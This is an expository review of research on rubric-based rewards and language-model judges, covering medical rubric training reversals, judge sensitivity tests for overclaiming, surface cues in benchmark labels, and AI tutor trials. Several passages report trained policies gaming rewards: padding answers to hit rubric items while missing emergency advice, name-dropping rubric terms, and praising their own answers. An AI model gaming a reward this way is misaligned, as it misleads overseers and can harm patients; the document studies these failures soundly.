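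A better judge can correct mistakes in how rubric items are applied, but it can't add items that the rubric lacks. Switching from the weak judge to the strong one cut the decline in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in science, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without rubrics.

These rubrics came from RubricHub, a software-generated collection, so the result may not hold for rubrics written by experts. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the items and gave more weight to avoiding faults. With ties excluded, judges given the physicians' rubrics preferred the trained model on 68% of prompts, while judges without them preferred the original on 57%. The reversal was much weaker, but the model had been trained on RubricHub's rubrics, so the comparison doesn't test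 what happens when a model is trained on physicians' rubrics.

### Physicians' items that moved in opposite directions

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a reversal between two sets of physician-written items. The researchers trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, on RubricHub's medical rubrics. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored its answers to HealthBench questions for rubric coverage and appropriateness. Rubric coverage uses the items written for each conversation, and appropriateness uses the shared items, which the policy had not trained on.

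Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A company that published only the coverage score would have reported an improvement. The same judge scored both, so the difference comes from the content of the items.

One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters, and the judge marked both shared items for that case as unmet. One of them is a warning against an emergency referral so wordy or unclear that it distracts the user from seeking care.

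### How easy items pay for a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the loss to adding up the item scores, which lets an answer's other merits offset a serious failure. The table shows this with an invented rubric for the feverish baby.

| Rubric item | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says when a fever needs emergency care | 10 | Met | Missed |
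| Asks the baby's age | 4 | Met | Met |
| Names other warning signs | 4 | Met | Met |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 4 | Missed | Met |
| Recommends fluids | 4 | Missed | Met |
| Recommends light clothing | 4 | Missed | Met |
| Reward when items add up separately | | 18/30 = 0.60 | 20/30 = 0.67 |
| Reward when the first three and last three form groups | | 18/30 = 0.60 | 12/30 = 0.40 |

The long answer wins under the ordinary sum even though it leaves out when the parent should go to the hospital. Grouped scoring gives an answer a group's weight only if it meets every item in the group, so the long answer gets nothing for the urgency items and the short answer wins.

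The researchers also measured this incentive before training, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming something from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. When they grouped the rubric items, naming something without discussing it no longer raised the reward.

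They then trained new policies on the same medical questions with different ways of scoring.

| How the training reward used the items | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Added up separately | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same, with answers limited to half the length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same, with critical items weighted more heavily | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same, with one general item added | 34.2 | 33.7 |
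| Grouped, with the wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score after reading the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Grouped and rewritten, with conditions that fail a group | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the same items recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, or about a third. The full method, which also rewrites each group and adds conditions such as failing an answer that delays urgent care, recovered 10.8. Most of the loss remained, partly because the group scores are still added together. In one real rubric, about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the group on recognizing an emergency has a weight of 59 out of 233 and the group on possible causes has 118, so an answer can miss the emergency and still earn most of the reward.

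The table also supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. The added item checks whether the answer addresses the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking. Adding it recovered 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping did, and combining it with the full grouping method raised appropriateness to 43.1. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* doesn't count this item as part of its method, because it tests nearly the same criteria as the physicians' shared items. But that overlap is a good reason to think the original rubrics had left those criteria out. Both omission and addition seem to contribute.

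A builder can look for such trade-offs in the rubric's own scores. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) split rubrics into separate aspects of quality and found that some aspects systematically got worse as the total score rose. This check needs no outside judge, but it can only find losses in qualities that the rubric measures.

The same rubrics did less harm when the researchers used them only to select answers. RubricHub includes ready-made answers, each chosen from six candidates because it had the highest rubric score. A model trained to imitate these answers scored 66.3 for appropriateness, well above the untrained model. The answers may have been good to begin with, but the result suggests that a rubric can be useful for choosing among a few answers and still be unsafe as a target for long training.

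### Where the reversal was absent or disputed

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained policies for science, dialogue and writing. Two language models judged the policies' answers against the untrained model's without seeing a rubric. The percentages below leave out ties and cases where a judge's verdict changed when the answers swapped places. The last column uses a broader appropriateness score covering four general qualities, such as addressing the main request first and avoiding repetition.

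| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model | Change in general appropriateness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1% | 90% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0% | 1% | +16.0 |

In writing, the trained model was better by every measure. In dialogue, both judges favored it even though its appropriateness score fell. In science, the judges disagreed. DeepSeek chose the trained model in 262 of 300 comparisons and the untrained one in three, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the trained model in 15 and the untrained one in 151.

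DeepSeek's science verdicts also conflict with its item scores. Among the trained model's answers that it preferred, at most 1% passed the item on avoiding unnecessary or repeated material, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers. When comparing whole answers, it evidently gave more weight to the extra completeness than to the added length. The same judge can therefore support either conclusion about the same answers, depending on whether researchers ask for an overall preference or separate scores.

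Exam questions with known answers give some evidence that doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the ordinary rubric-trained model's score fell from 65.2% before training to 62.6% after, while the score of a version with 8 billion parameters hardly changed. On a set of difficult science questions, the smaller model rose from 41.1% to 44.7% and the larger from 42.9% to 49.8%, although the smaller model's score varied widely between training runs. The medical policy apparently lost little medical knowledge. Its lower appropriateness score probably has more to do with how it used that knowledge in its answers and how the judge reacted to them.

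### What the rubric-free judges prefer

The main limitation of both reversal studies is that the rubric-free judges are language models with their own biases. A judge biased against long answers will give lower scores to a policy that writes them, whether or not patients mind the length. Unlike the outside judges in the Vanguard project, these judges had no known answers to check against.

The panel also had instructions, which amount to a short rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues told the panel to rate completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Two of those five criteria penalize extra material. The scale for factual correctness counts errors and gives the lowest mark for five or more, so a longer answer can lose points even if the same share of its claims is wrong. This seems to have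 happened to some extent, since the policy's answers contained more false claims as it met more of the "include this" items, but the proportion hardly changed. Five errors in a long medical answer may well be worse for a patient than two in a short one, but the higher count doesn't mean the model became less accurate.

On HealthBench's existing labels, DeepSeek's macro-F1 agreement with physicians was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. But those labels are for ordinary answers, and the trained policy's answers averaged 11,700 characters, about four times the length of the untrained model's. Physicians didn't label any of the trained policy's answers, so it isn't known whether DeepSeek grades them as physicians would.

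The size of the reversal also depends on the judge. The medical policy's score on the shared physician items fell under both judges, by 28.1 points under DeepSeek but only 8.2 under Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training judge. This gap fits the earlier numerical model, in which an outside rater who shares the reward's bias gives the reward too much credit. It could also mean that DeepSeek scores long answers too low.

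A rubric-free judge can also miss damage. In one of the experiments with deliberately biased judges, a policy being trained to follow instructions learned to praise its own answers. Its strict score on IFBench, a test of following checkable instructions, fell from 31.7 to 23.7. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares whole answers, it scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model. The researchers suspect the Arena-Hard judge favored the same habits that the biased reward encouraged.

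### Human graders with and without the rubric

Using human graders avoids a language model's preferences, but the errors they can detect depend on their instructions. The two authors who checked the baseline judge in those experiments had to use its rubrics, so they could catch misapplied items but not criteria the rubrics omitted.

If those authors had used RubricHub's rubrics to grade the medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained, they would probably have agreed with the panel that the policy's answers had improved. The average difference of 0.095 between their scores and the judge's also combines different points in training. A judge could be nearly perfect early on and much too generous later, and still have a low average error. The check would have been more informative if it had reported the difference separately for early and late answers, and shown whether the judge scored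 too high or too low.

In a separate audit, five authors rated 120 answers without knowing the reward or the training step. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90, but they were rating how visible the planted habit (such as self-praise) was, not the answer's quality.

*RAR^2* comes closer to the human test that the reversal studies lack. Experts compared two policies' answers to 100 HealthBench questions, blind and without a rubric. In 72 cases they preferred the policy trained with a new rubric method, in 9 they preferred the one trained with an older method, and 19 were ties. Both policies had trained on rubrics, so the result doesn't show whether either was better than the original model. Including the original model's answers would have tested that.

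## Editing a claim to see whether the judge notices

Two policies' answers usually differ in many ways, so a judge's preference for one doesn't show which difference the judge responded to. A more controlled test is to change one thing in a text and see whether the verdict changes when it should. Chen and colleagues apply this test to judges that decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence.

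### Why the test needs two numbers

Some edits to a claim don't affect the construct being judged. For example, rewording a claim in more formal language doesn't change whether it overclaims. Invariance is the share of such edits after which the judge's verdict stays the same. Other edits do affect the construct, such as replacing "some patients" with "all patients" when the evidence covers only some. Sensitivity is the share of these edits after which the verdict changes.

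A judge that passes every claim without reading it has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, and the scores are swapped for a judge that reverses its verdict after every edit. Both judges are useless, and each averages 0.5 across the two scores, the same as a judge that flips a coin.

Real judges can also gain on one measure while losing on the other. Chen and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured sensitivity in judges before, but Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, had tested judges with 1,884 damaging edits and 516 harmless ones. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo kept its score after 71% of the harmless edits and changed it after 43% of the edits that damaged long-form writing. With a rubric and a named quality to assess, the figures were 97% and 14%. Anyone who measured only invariance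 would have concluded that the rubric improved the judge. (The rubric's three-point scale left little room for small deductions, but widening it to five points helped only slightly.)

The direction in which a verdict changes matters too. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small judge scored 493 pairs of responses, each with one response written to satisfy a rubric and one written to violate it. Its verdicts differed in the right direction for 37.7% of pairs and in the wrong direction for 17.8%. Chen and colleagues' definition of sensitivity would count both, giving 55.5%.

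### Seven judges and 342 edits

Chen and colleagues started with sentences that matched their evidence. A model from one family wrote the edits, and a model from a second family checked that the facts and style were otherwise unchanged. The judges came from other families. Three people then compared the sentences in each of 478 pairs, without knowing which was the edit, and decided whether either claimed more than the evidence supported. On average, two of them agreed 85% of the time. The final test used 246 edits that changed the correct verdict and 96 that didn't.

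People had to decide whether each edit made the claim stronger, because a model had done this badly in an earlier version of the procedure. It rejected all 12 valid edits, each time identifying the change but classifying it as unimportant. Filtering the test this way would have left only edits whose effect a model could already recognize.

Each judge scored the sentences, and the researchers chose the cut-off that turned scores into verdicts. Suppose a judge gives a claim 7 for how well it fits its evidence and the edited version 5. The verdict changes with a cut-off of 6 but not with a cut-off of 4. To compare judges fairly, they used cut-offs that kept each judge's invariance at 0.90 or above.

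At those cut-offs, average invariance was 0.945 and average sensitivity was 0.319. Invariance was high partly because of how the researchers chose the cut-offs, so the main finding is the low sensitivity. The judges missed about two-thirds of the changes that mattered, though their verdicts changed nearly six times as often after those edits as after harmless ones.

Sensitivity ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. All seven judges were small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better. The claims reportedly came from four domains, but the paper doesn't name them or give separate results for each. The invariance figure covers only changes in formatting, formality and clause order. The researchers dropped the edits that added length because the annotators couldn't agree on them, so the test doesn't measure the bias toward long answers that rubric training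 may encourage.

In *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), two newer models judged solutions to school math problems correctly 96% to 98% of the time, but caught only 41% to 68% of the solutions that another model had deliberately damaged. Some misses may reflect poor edits, since a model also checked the damage. Changing the model that wrote the edits raised one judge's detection rate from 49% to 68%.

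### Widening a claim and strengthening it

Chen and colleagues distinguish two ways to overclaim. Widening makes a claim cover more cases, while strengthening makes it more definite about the same cases. The sentences below are adapted from their example.

| Version | Claim | Average sensitivity to this kind of edit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The method may improve forecasts in this river basin | |
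| Widened | The method may improve forecasts in all river basins | 0.383 |
| Strengthened | The method improves forecasts in this river basin | 0.262 |

All seven judges were more sensitive to widening a claim than to strengthening it, though for Llama 4 Scout the difference was only 0.003. The average difference was 0.121, with an interval of 0.052 to 0.189. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted a difference of 0.33, reasoning that strengthening a claim often means deleting a word and that judges overlook deletions.

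The results for individual edits don't fit that explanation well. Judges caught 38% of the edits that deleted a condition, such as the circumstances in which researchers observed an effect. They caught only 24% of those that added a word such as "substantially", even though the added word is visible in the text. Judges also caught deleted conditions more often than two of the four kinds of widening. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a different grouping of the edits, which they tried afterward, fits the results somewhat better.

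The paper's abstract also reports that asking a model to be accurate has opposite effects on the two kinds of overclaiming, but the researchers had only predicted this and hadn't run the experiment.

If a judge with these weaknesses supplied the reward, a policy could drop "may" from its claims and usually pay no penalty.

### Labels that surface form can predict

Chen and colleagues also asked why ordinary benchmarks hadn't exposed this weakness. They suspected that a judge could match many benchmark labels without assessing the quality the labels stand for. To test this, they trained simple classifiers to predict which of two answers each benchmark preferred from features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters.

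| Label set | Correct predictions | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% | 0.35 |
| RewardBench | 62.4% | 0.25 |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% | 0.25 |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% | 0.10 |

The classifiers reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in four public sets, which is 5 to 17 percentage points better than the 50% expected from guessing. The paper describes this range as covering five sets, but it excludes the fifth, HelpSteer2, because that set rates single answers.

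Part of a judge's agreement could therefore come from surface form, but a good judge's agreement is much higher than the surface classifier's. In the audit of 21 judges, the best judge on MT-Bench matched 85% of human choices. The surface classifier's advantage over guessing was about half as large as that judge's. On RewardBench, the audited judges had kappas of 0.62 to 0.90, compared with 0.25 for the classifier.

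A link between surface form and preference is not always a flaw in the labels. A longer answer may be better because it contains more useful information. The classifiers also saw strings of up to five characters, which include many whole words, so they had some access to content. Chen and colleagues say the problem shows up mainly when a classifier compares two answers rather than rating one at a time, but they report the comparisons as percentages and the single ratings as kappas. When both are expressed as kappas, the results for the four sets in the table are similar, at 0.10 to 0.35 for comparisons and 0.20 to 0.30 for single ratings.

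Trying to remove one surface cue can introduce another. RewardBench's designers tried to stop judges from succeeding by favoring long answers, but in the released data the shorter answer is correct 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench gives each answer in three styles, which probably explains why its labels were the hardest to predict from surface form. The easiest to predict were the labels in a set of scientific claims built by some of the same researchers, which were based on how each text was generated. Surface form predicted 99.6% of those labels, so agreement with them is almost no evidence that a judge understands overclaiming.

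Length can also distort comparisons between AI systems. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) scored five models' answers to Reddit questions with BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity to reference texts. On one version of the measure, the models seemed to differ by up to 0.63 standard deviations. Controlling for length reduced the largest difference to 0.09.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

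Campbell and Fiske set out a similar pair of requirements for psychological measures in 1959. Convergent validity means different methods of measuring the same trait agree. Discriminant validity means a measure doesn't agree too closely with measures of other traits. They proposed checking both with a table of correlations covering at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods.

One of their examples comes from a 1936 study of a social intelligence test. Three of the test's parts, covering memory for names and faces, sense of humor and recognition of mental states, correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of a general mental alertness test. The scores therefore gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate trait.

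Sensitivity resembles convergent validity because the judge's verdicts have to change when human readers think they should. Invariance resembles discriminant validity because the verdicts must not depend on unrelated features such as formatting. Edits have an advantage over correlations because when only one feature of a text changes, a consistent change in verdicts must come from that feature.

Chen and colleagues tested only one construct, and every edit meant to change the verdict made a claim go beyond its evidence. A judge could therefore do well by penalizing confident words such as "all" without checking the evidence. Researchers could test for this by adding the same words to claims where the evidence supports the stronger wording. The verdict should stay the same, and a change would suggest that the judge was penalizing the words themselves.

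### Who decides which edits matter

Campbell and Fiske observed that whether something counts as a trait or an unwanted influence depends on what the tester wants to measure. A tendency to agree with every statement spoils most questionnaires, but a psychologist studying acquiescence wants to measure it. Likewise, making a sentence more formal should change the judge's verdict if the judge is meant to assess tone, but not if it is meant to assess overclaiming.

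Circularity can return when the rubric determines which edits count as harmful. In one of Hassell and colleagues' tests, a planning model left changes of length out of the harmless edits because the rubric rewarded depth. That was the right choice for testing whether the judge followed the rubric, but the test can't show whether the rubric should reward depth. If a physician's rubric rewards long lists of possible diagnoses, deleting a diagnosis counts as damage, and a judge passes by lowering the response's score. Hassell and colleagues acknowledge that a judge can pass every such test and still apply an incorrect rubric.

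Human annotators reduce this problem, but they need instructions. Chen and colleagues' instructions explain that removing "may" widens a claim even though it adds no words, because annotators who looked only for added content would miss the change. The annotators' agreement on such edits therefore partly reflects what they were taught. If a judge doesn't detect a missing "may", it might be wrong, or its output might match how most people read the sentence. To help settle this, people who haven't seen the instructions could read one version or the other and say how likely they think the method is to work.

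The annotators disagreed most on cases the instructions didn't cover. For example, some edits added a description, such as changing "aerosols" to "aerosols, the artificially designed particles". One annotator usually thought this made the sentence claim more, but the other two almost never did.

### Writing edits for vaguer qualities

Overclaiming suits this method because a few words can create it. Broader qualities are harder to edit, but researchers can sometimes break them into parts. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, treated a paper's soundness as a chain from methods to results, conclusions and findings. They broke one link at a time in nearly 150 papers, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause. These flaws had no significant effect on reviews written by AI systems. The test works for soundness as they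 define it, but readers who care more about whether a study's question was worthwhile would need different edits.

In *Beyond Agreement*, Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) edited essays to test features that scoring rubrics have in common, including organization. When they shuffled an essay's sentences, the models that agreed best with human raters barely changed their scores, which fell on average by at most 0.19 on a five-point scale. GPT-4 agreed less well with the raters, but its average scores fell somewhat more on one of the two sets of essays, by 0.24 to 0.29. The researchers didn't test content, because changing it also changes an essay's language.

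Helpfulness is even vaguer. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) have a language model rewrite answers to be more or less helpful, and point out that the wording of the instruction determines what "helpful" means. Rewriting can also have side effects, such as correcting typos, so they rewrite each answer twice. Suppose an unhelpful answer with typos scores 4, and a helpful rewrite without typos scores 7. If a second rewrite makes the answer unhelpful again but leaves the typos corrected, it might score 5. Comparing 7 with 5 instead of 4 removes the effect of the typos.

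This correction works only if the side effects are the same in both directions. Making an answer more helpful often lengthens it, while the opposite edit often shortens it, so the measured effect of helpfulness may still include the effect of length. The model's rewrites may also not match what the user means by helpfulness.

Narrower edits are easier for outsiders to check. For medical advice, a researcher could delete the sentence about when to go to the hospital, then ask patients whether they would still know what to do. If they wouldn't, a good judge should give the edited advice a lower score.

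## AI tutors: teaching rubrics and measured learning

In education, researchers can test whether people learned anything from the help they received. Google began evaluating its AI tutors with rubrics in 2024 and has since run randomized trials that measured what students learned. The reports on those trials don't show whether higher rubric scores go with more learning.

### From teaching principles to rubric items

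Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, described LearnLM-Tutor, a version of Google's Gemini 1.0 they had adapted for one-to-one tutoring. To find out what people wanted from a tutor, they first held workshops in the UK with 60 learners, mostly university students, and 34 educators, mostly high school teachers, and interviewed a few others. Some learners didn't want a tutor to give too much away, because they took pride in working things out themselves.

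The team combined these views with research on learning and settled on five principles: encourage active learning, avoid overloading students, help them think about their own thinking, stimulate their curiosity, and adapt to their goals and needs. Teachers then helped turn the principles into behaviors that a rater could look for. One rubric had 27 statements about a whole conversation, such as "The tutor does not give away answers too quickly." Another listed nine things a tutor might do in a single message, such as pointing out a mistake.

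Learners helped shape this rubric, so it depended less on experts' views than HealthBench's did. But the same principles also shaped the training. Teachers wrote sample conversations showing the behavior the team wanted, and the team trained LearnLM-Tutor on them. High ratings therefore partly show that the model learned what the team set out to teach it.

The raters had teaching expertise and were recruited online. They didn't agree very well about individual messages, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.36 for LearnLM-Tutor and 0.33 for Gemini 1.0. For LearnLM-Tutor, alpha was about 0.66 on whether a message explained concepts clearly or kept the student participating, but only 0.07 on whether it inspired interest and 0.02 on whether the tutor monitored the student's motivation.

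### Checking the automated judges

Human ratings were slow and expensive, so Jurenka and colleagues also used a language model, PaLM 2, as a judge. Each prompt covered one behavior, such as staying on topic. For some tasks, the judge also received information that the tutor lacked, such as the student's mistake. The team developed LearnLM-Tutor mainly by trying to raise the judge's scores, and had people rate each new version.

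Jurenka and colleagues report a "surprisingly strong correlation" between the judge's average scores and human ratings across successive versions of one tutor. The human ratings of its teaching rose with every version, from 0.57 for the earliest to 0.94 for the fifth, so anything else that rose over the same period would also correlate strongly with them. The version number, for example, correlates with the ratings at 0.91.

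More recent tutoring benchmarks compare the judge with experts on individual answers, which is a better test of the judge. Their builders still tend to conclude too much from it:

- *MMTutorBench* (2025) treats a correlation of 0.725 with experts' scores as confirming that its method is valid. Two model judges correlated above 0.98 with each other, so they had much more in common with one another than with the experts.
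- *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) calls its judge a reliable proxy for human judgment because the two agreed on 89.8% of verdicts in a sample of 300 cases.
- *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, describes a kappa of 0.746 with the raters' majority vote as "strong validity evidence". The raters' alpha with one another was 0.362, though the paper does point out that a majority vote is an easier target than a single rater.
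- In *ExplainRoute* (2026), a study of programming tutors, three teaching assistants checked the judge by applying the judge's own rubric. The paper states plainly that it does not measure student learning.

### When learners and reviewers disagree

By December 2024, Google had stopped trying to build one definition of good teaching into the model. *LearnLM* (2024) argues that the right behavior varies too much between subjects, ages and cultures, and that teachers or developers should specify it. Raters labeled how well answers followed such instructions, and the team trained a reward model on those labels. Agreement with the instructions is a sensible goal here because the people who write them are deciding how the tutor should behave, and can hardly be wrong about their own choice.

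The team still used a rubric, now with 29 items, to evaluate the finished tutor, and acknowledged that it was "unclear how well the results translate to improvements in learning outcomes".

In that evaluation, one group of educators played students and chatted with the tutors, and another group read the transcripts. The readers preferred LearnLM to Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the role-players had no substantial preference. In a smaller study, 18 medical students played the learners and had no clear preference between LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the nine physician educators who reviewed their conversations preferred LearnLM.

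*Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025) reports a similar split. The 189 educators who acted as students ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally for helping them reach their learning goals, but 206 reviewers consistently ranked Gemini first. One educator said they would have loved ChatGPT-4o "as a lazy student" but thought it was "not good at all" as a tutor.

Google's explanation is that students often like help that gets them to the answer quickly, even if it teaches them little. That is plausible, but the reviewers may also prefer tutors that ask questions because their profession favors that approach. The reviewers' preferences can't show which tutor taught more.

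### A classroom trial in the UK

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial that Google ran with Eedi, an online math platform, in May and June 2025. It involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. Whenever a student got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offered help. 91 students, chosen at random, got a prewritten hint about their mistake, and the other 74 chatted with a tutor. For each chat, the platform randomly chose either a human tutor or LearnLM, whose messages a human tutor checked before the student saw them.

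| Students who then answered correctly | Hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit, including the retry | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| The first question in the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The measured benefit of tutoring depends heavily on which outcome is used. Human tutors beat hints by 26 percentage points when students retried the same question, but by less than 5 points on the next topic. A tutor could push the success rate on retries close to 100% by giving away the answer, and a policy rewarded for that rate would probably learn to do so. Performance on the next topic is a better test of learning, though it doesn't show what students remembered months later.

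LearnLM's lead of 5.5 points over human tutors on the next topic is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4. The result also reflects the work of the supervising tutors, who sent 74% of LearnLM's messages unchanged and edited or rewrote the rest. Their most common reason for editing, given for 44% of the edits, was to adjust the pace so that students didn't become exasperated. One tutor described LearnLM prompting a child to explore an answer further when the child just wanted to leave.

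These tutors limited their questioning, a habit that teaching rubrics often reward. In 2024, Jurenka and colleagues also heard that earlier versions of their tutor frustrated people with unnecessary questions, so they made it less reluctant to give answers. Its rating for not giving answers away too quickly fell, and its rating for not asking too many questions rose. The best amount of questioning depends on the student, and a rubric's weights can't determine it without evidence about how students respond.

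### Trials in Sierra Leone and Chile

The largest of Google's published trials so far took place in Sierra Leone in late 2025. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 students in 48 math classrooms at 12 schools. The researchers randomly assigned half the classrooms to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned and led these lessons, and students usually worked in pairs on a shared device. The other classrooms continued with ordinary lessons.

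Students in the Gemini classrooms finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead after adjustment for earlier scores, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be tiny or very large. An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and calculated the scores without knowing which classrooms had used Gemini, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the tutoring.

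The results differed widely between grades. The estimated gain was about 0.35 standard deviations in grade 8, but in grade 7 the students who used Gemini did 0.08 standard deviations worse than those who didn't. There were only 16 grade 7 classrooms, so this may not hold up elsewhere. Students who were already good at math also gained more.

The same report describes Gemini's tutoring as high in pedagogical quality. Its evidence is that another Gemini model classified 76% of the tutor's messages as questions that guide the student and only 2% as direct solutions. Those figures may well be accurate, but they can't explain why the feature apparently helped one grade and not the other.

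A randomized study at a selective university in Chile tested an AI assistant built for an econometrics course, across seven sections of the course. Encouraging students to use the assistant raised reported use but did not improve their midterm results. Before the final exam, guidance on using it for learning led students to treat it more like a tutor and improved their exam performance. The benefit apparently depended on how students used the assistant, so a builder can't assume that a tutor will help just because experts like how it teaches.

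### Do higher rubric scores go with more learning?

Neither of Google's trials answers this question. The UK report gives learning outcomes and the tutors' edits, but no rubric scores for the sessions. In Sierra Leone, students shared devices, so the researchers couldn't match conversations to individual test results. They plan to link specific tutoring moves to learning in later trials.

The closest evidence comes from human teachers. The Measures of Effective Teaching project, which the Gates Foundation funded from 2009, recruited about 3,000 teachers in US school districts. The researchers filmed lessons, had trained observers score them with several established rubrics, and compared the scores with how much each teacher's students gained on tests. The correlations were positive but weak, mostly between about 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.3, rubric scores would account for 9% of the variation in gains.

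Noise makes these correlations look weaker than the real relationship, because one lesson is a small sample of a teacher's work and one class's test gains depend partly on luck. If both measures had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as 0.2. An eager class can also bias the correlations upward by making a lesson look better and learning more. To address this, the project randomly assigned classes to teachers in its second year. Teachers it had rated more effective did produce larger gains, but those ratings combined observations with student surveys and earlier test results, so the finding isn't a test of the rubrics alone.

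These results modestly support teaching rubrics. They suggest that observers can recognize some of what helps students learn, but that a teacher with a high score may not be especially effective. The relationship between scores and learning could be even weaker for an AI tutor trained on a rubric, which might learn to ask a question in every message whether or not the student needs one.

Researchers could test this directly by building two versions of a tutor that differ mainly on one rubric item, such as how long they keep asking questions before explaining the answer, and randomly assigning students to them. If students don't learn more from the version that scores higher on that item, researchers should reduce the item's weight or remove it from the rubric. Comparing high-scoring and low-scoring sessions would be easier but less convincing, because a tutor behaves differently when a student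 is struggling.

### The limits of test scores

Learning outcomes are too slow to serve as the reward for most training. Training a policy requires scores for thousands of answers, but the Sierra Leone trial took nine weeks and produced one uncertain average. Google also replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro after the first six weeks. Outcomes are more useful for occasionally checking a rubric than for replacing it.

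Experts also write the tests. Oxford MeasurEd devoted half of its questions to material from the trial period and half to broader math skills, and a different mix might have produced a different gain. But its experts were judging students' math rather than the tutor's manner, so the scores are a more independent criterion than the hospital diagnoses in Goldberg's study, which were themselves clinical judgments. A tutor could still raise scores by drilling students on whatever the test covers.

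The measured effect of a tutor can also depend on when students are tested. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) studied math practice with a mastery rule, under which students aimed for three correct answers in a row. The rule helped more students reach that goal but did not by itself improve their results on a delayed test. Combining the rule with AI help produced the most promising delayed results, though these were only marginally significant. A builder who measured only success during practice would have wrongly concluded that the rule alone was sufficient to improve learning.

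Tests also leave out some of what teachers and students care about. One UK tutor liked to greet returning students by name, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no record of earlier sessions. Teachers in Sierra Leone described children rushing to class to use Gemini. A math test reflects such things only if they raise scores within a few weeks, but a student's interest in math may help them years later, and many teachers would value it even if it didn't.

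Google's rubrics include these qualities, but inspiring interest and monitoring motivation were among the items on which the 2024 raters agreed least, so the scores on those items are weak evidence of whether a tutor does either. It would be better to ask students whether they want to learn more, and to see whether they come back when nobody requires it.

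## Company rules for AI behaviour compared with public judgment

AI companies write rules about whether a chatbot should write erotica, argue one side of a political question or refuse a request that might be dangerous, and they train their models to follow these rules. Researchers can find out whether an AI tutor works by testing its students, but no test can show whether a chatbot should do these things. Public opinion is one of the few sources of outside evidence about whether the rules are good.

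### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe an early reward of this kind from OpenAI. They used a simplified policy covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Depending on the request, the policy calls for full help, a brief refusal or a gentler refusal that acknowledges the user's distress. The team turned it into 21 yes-or-no statements, such as "Response contains a short apology." A judge estimates how likely each statement is to be true of an answer, and the reward is

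total reward = helpfulness score + w₁·p₁ + w₂·p₂ + … + w_N·p_N.

The helpfulness score comes from an ordinary reward model trained on human preferences. The p's are mostly the judge's probabilities. To set the weights, the team generated good and bad answers, ranked them by the policy, and chose weights that put the total rewards in the same order.

The method addressed a problem with human labels. In one experiment, some annotators favored replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help people elsewhere. A written rule can prevent this, but rule authors can make the same mistake, as with HealthBench's Brazilian emergency number.

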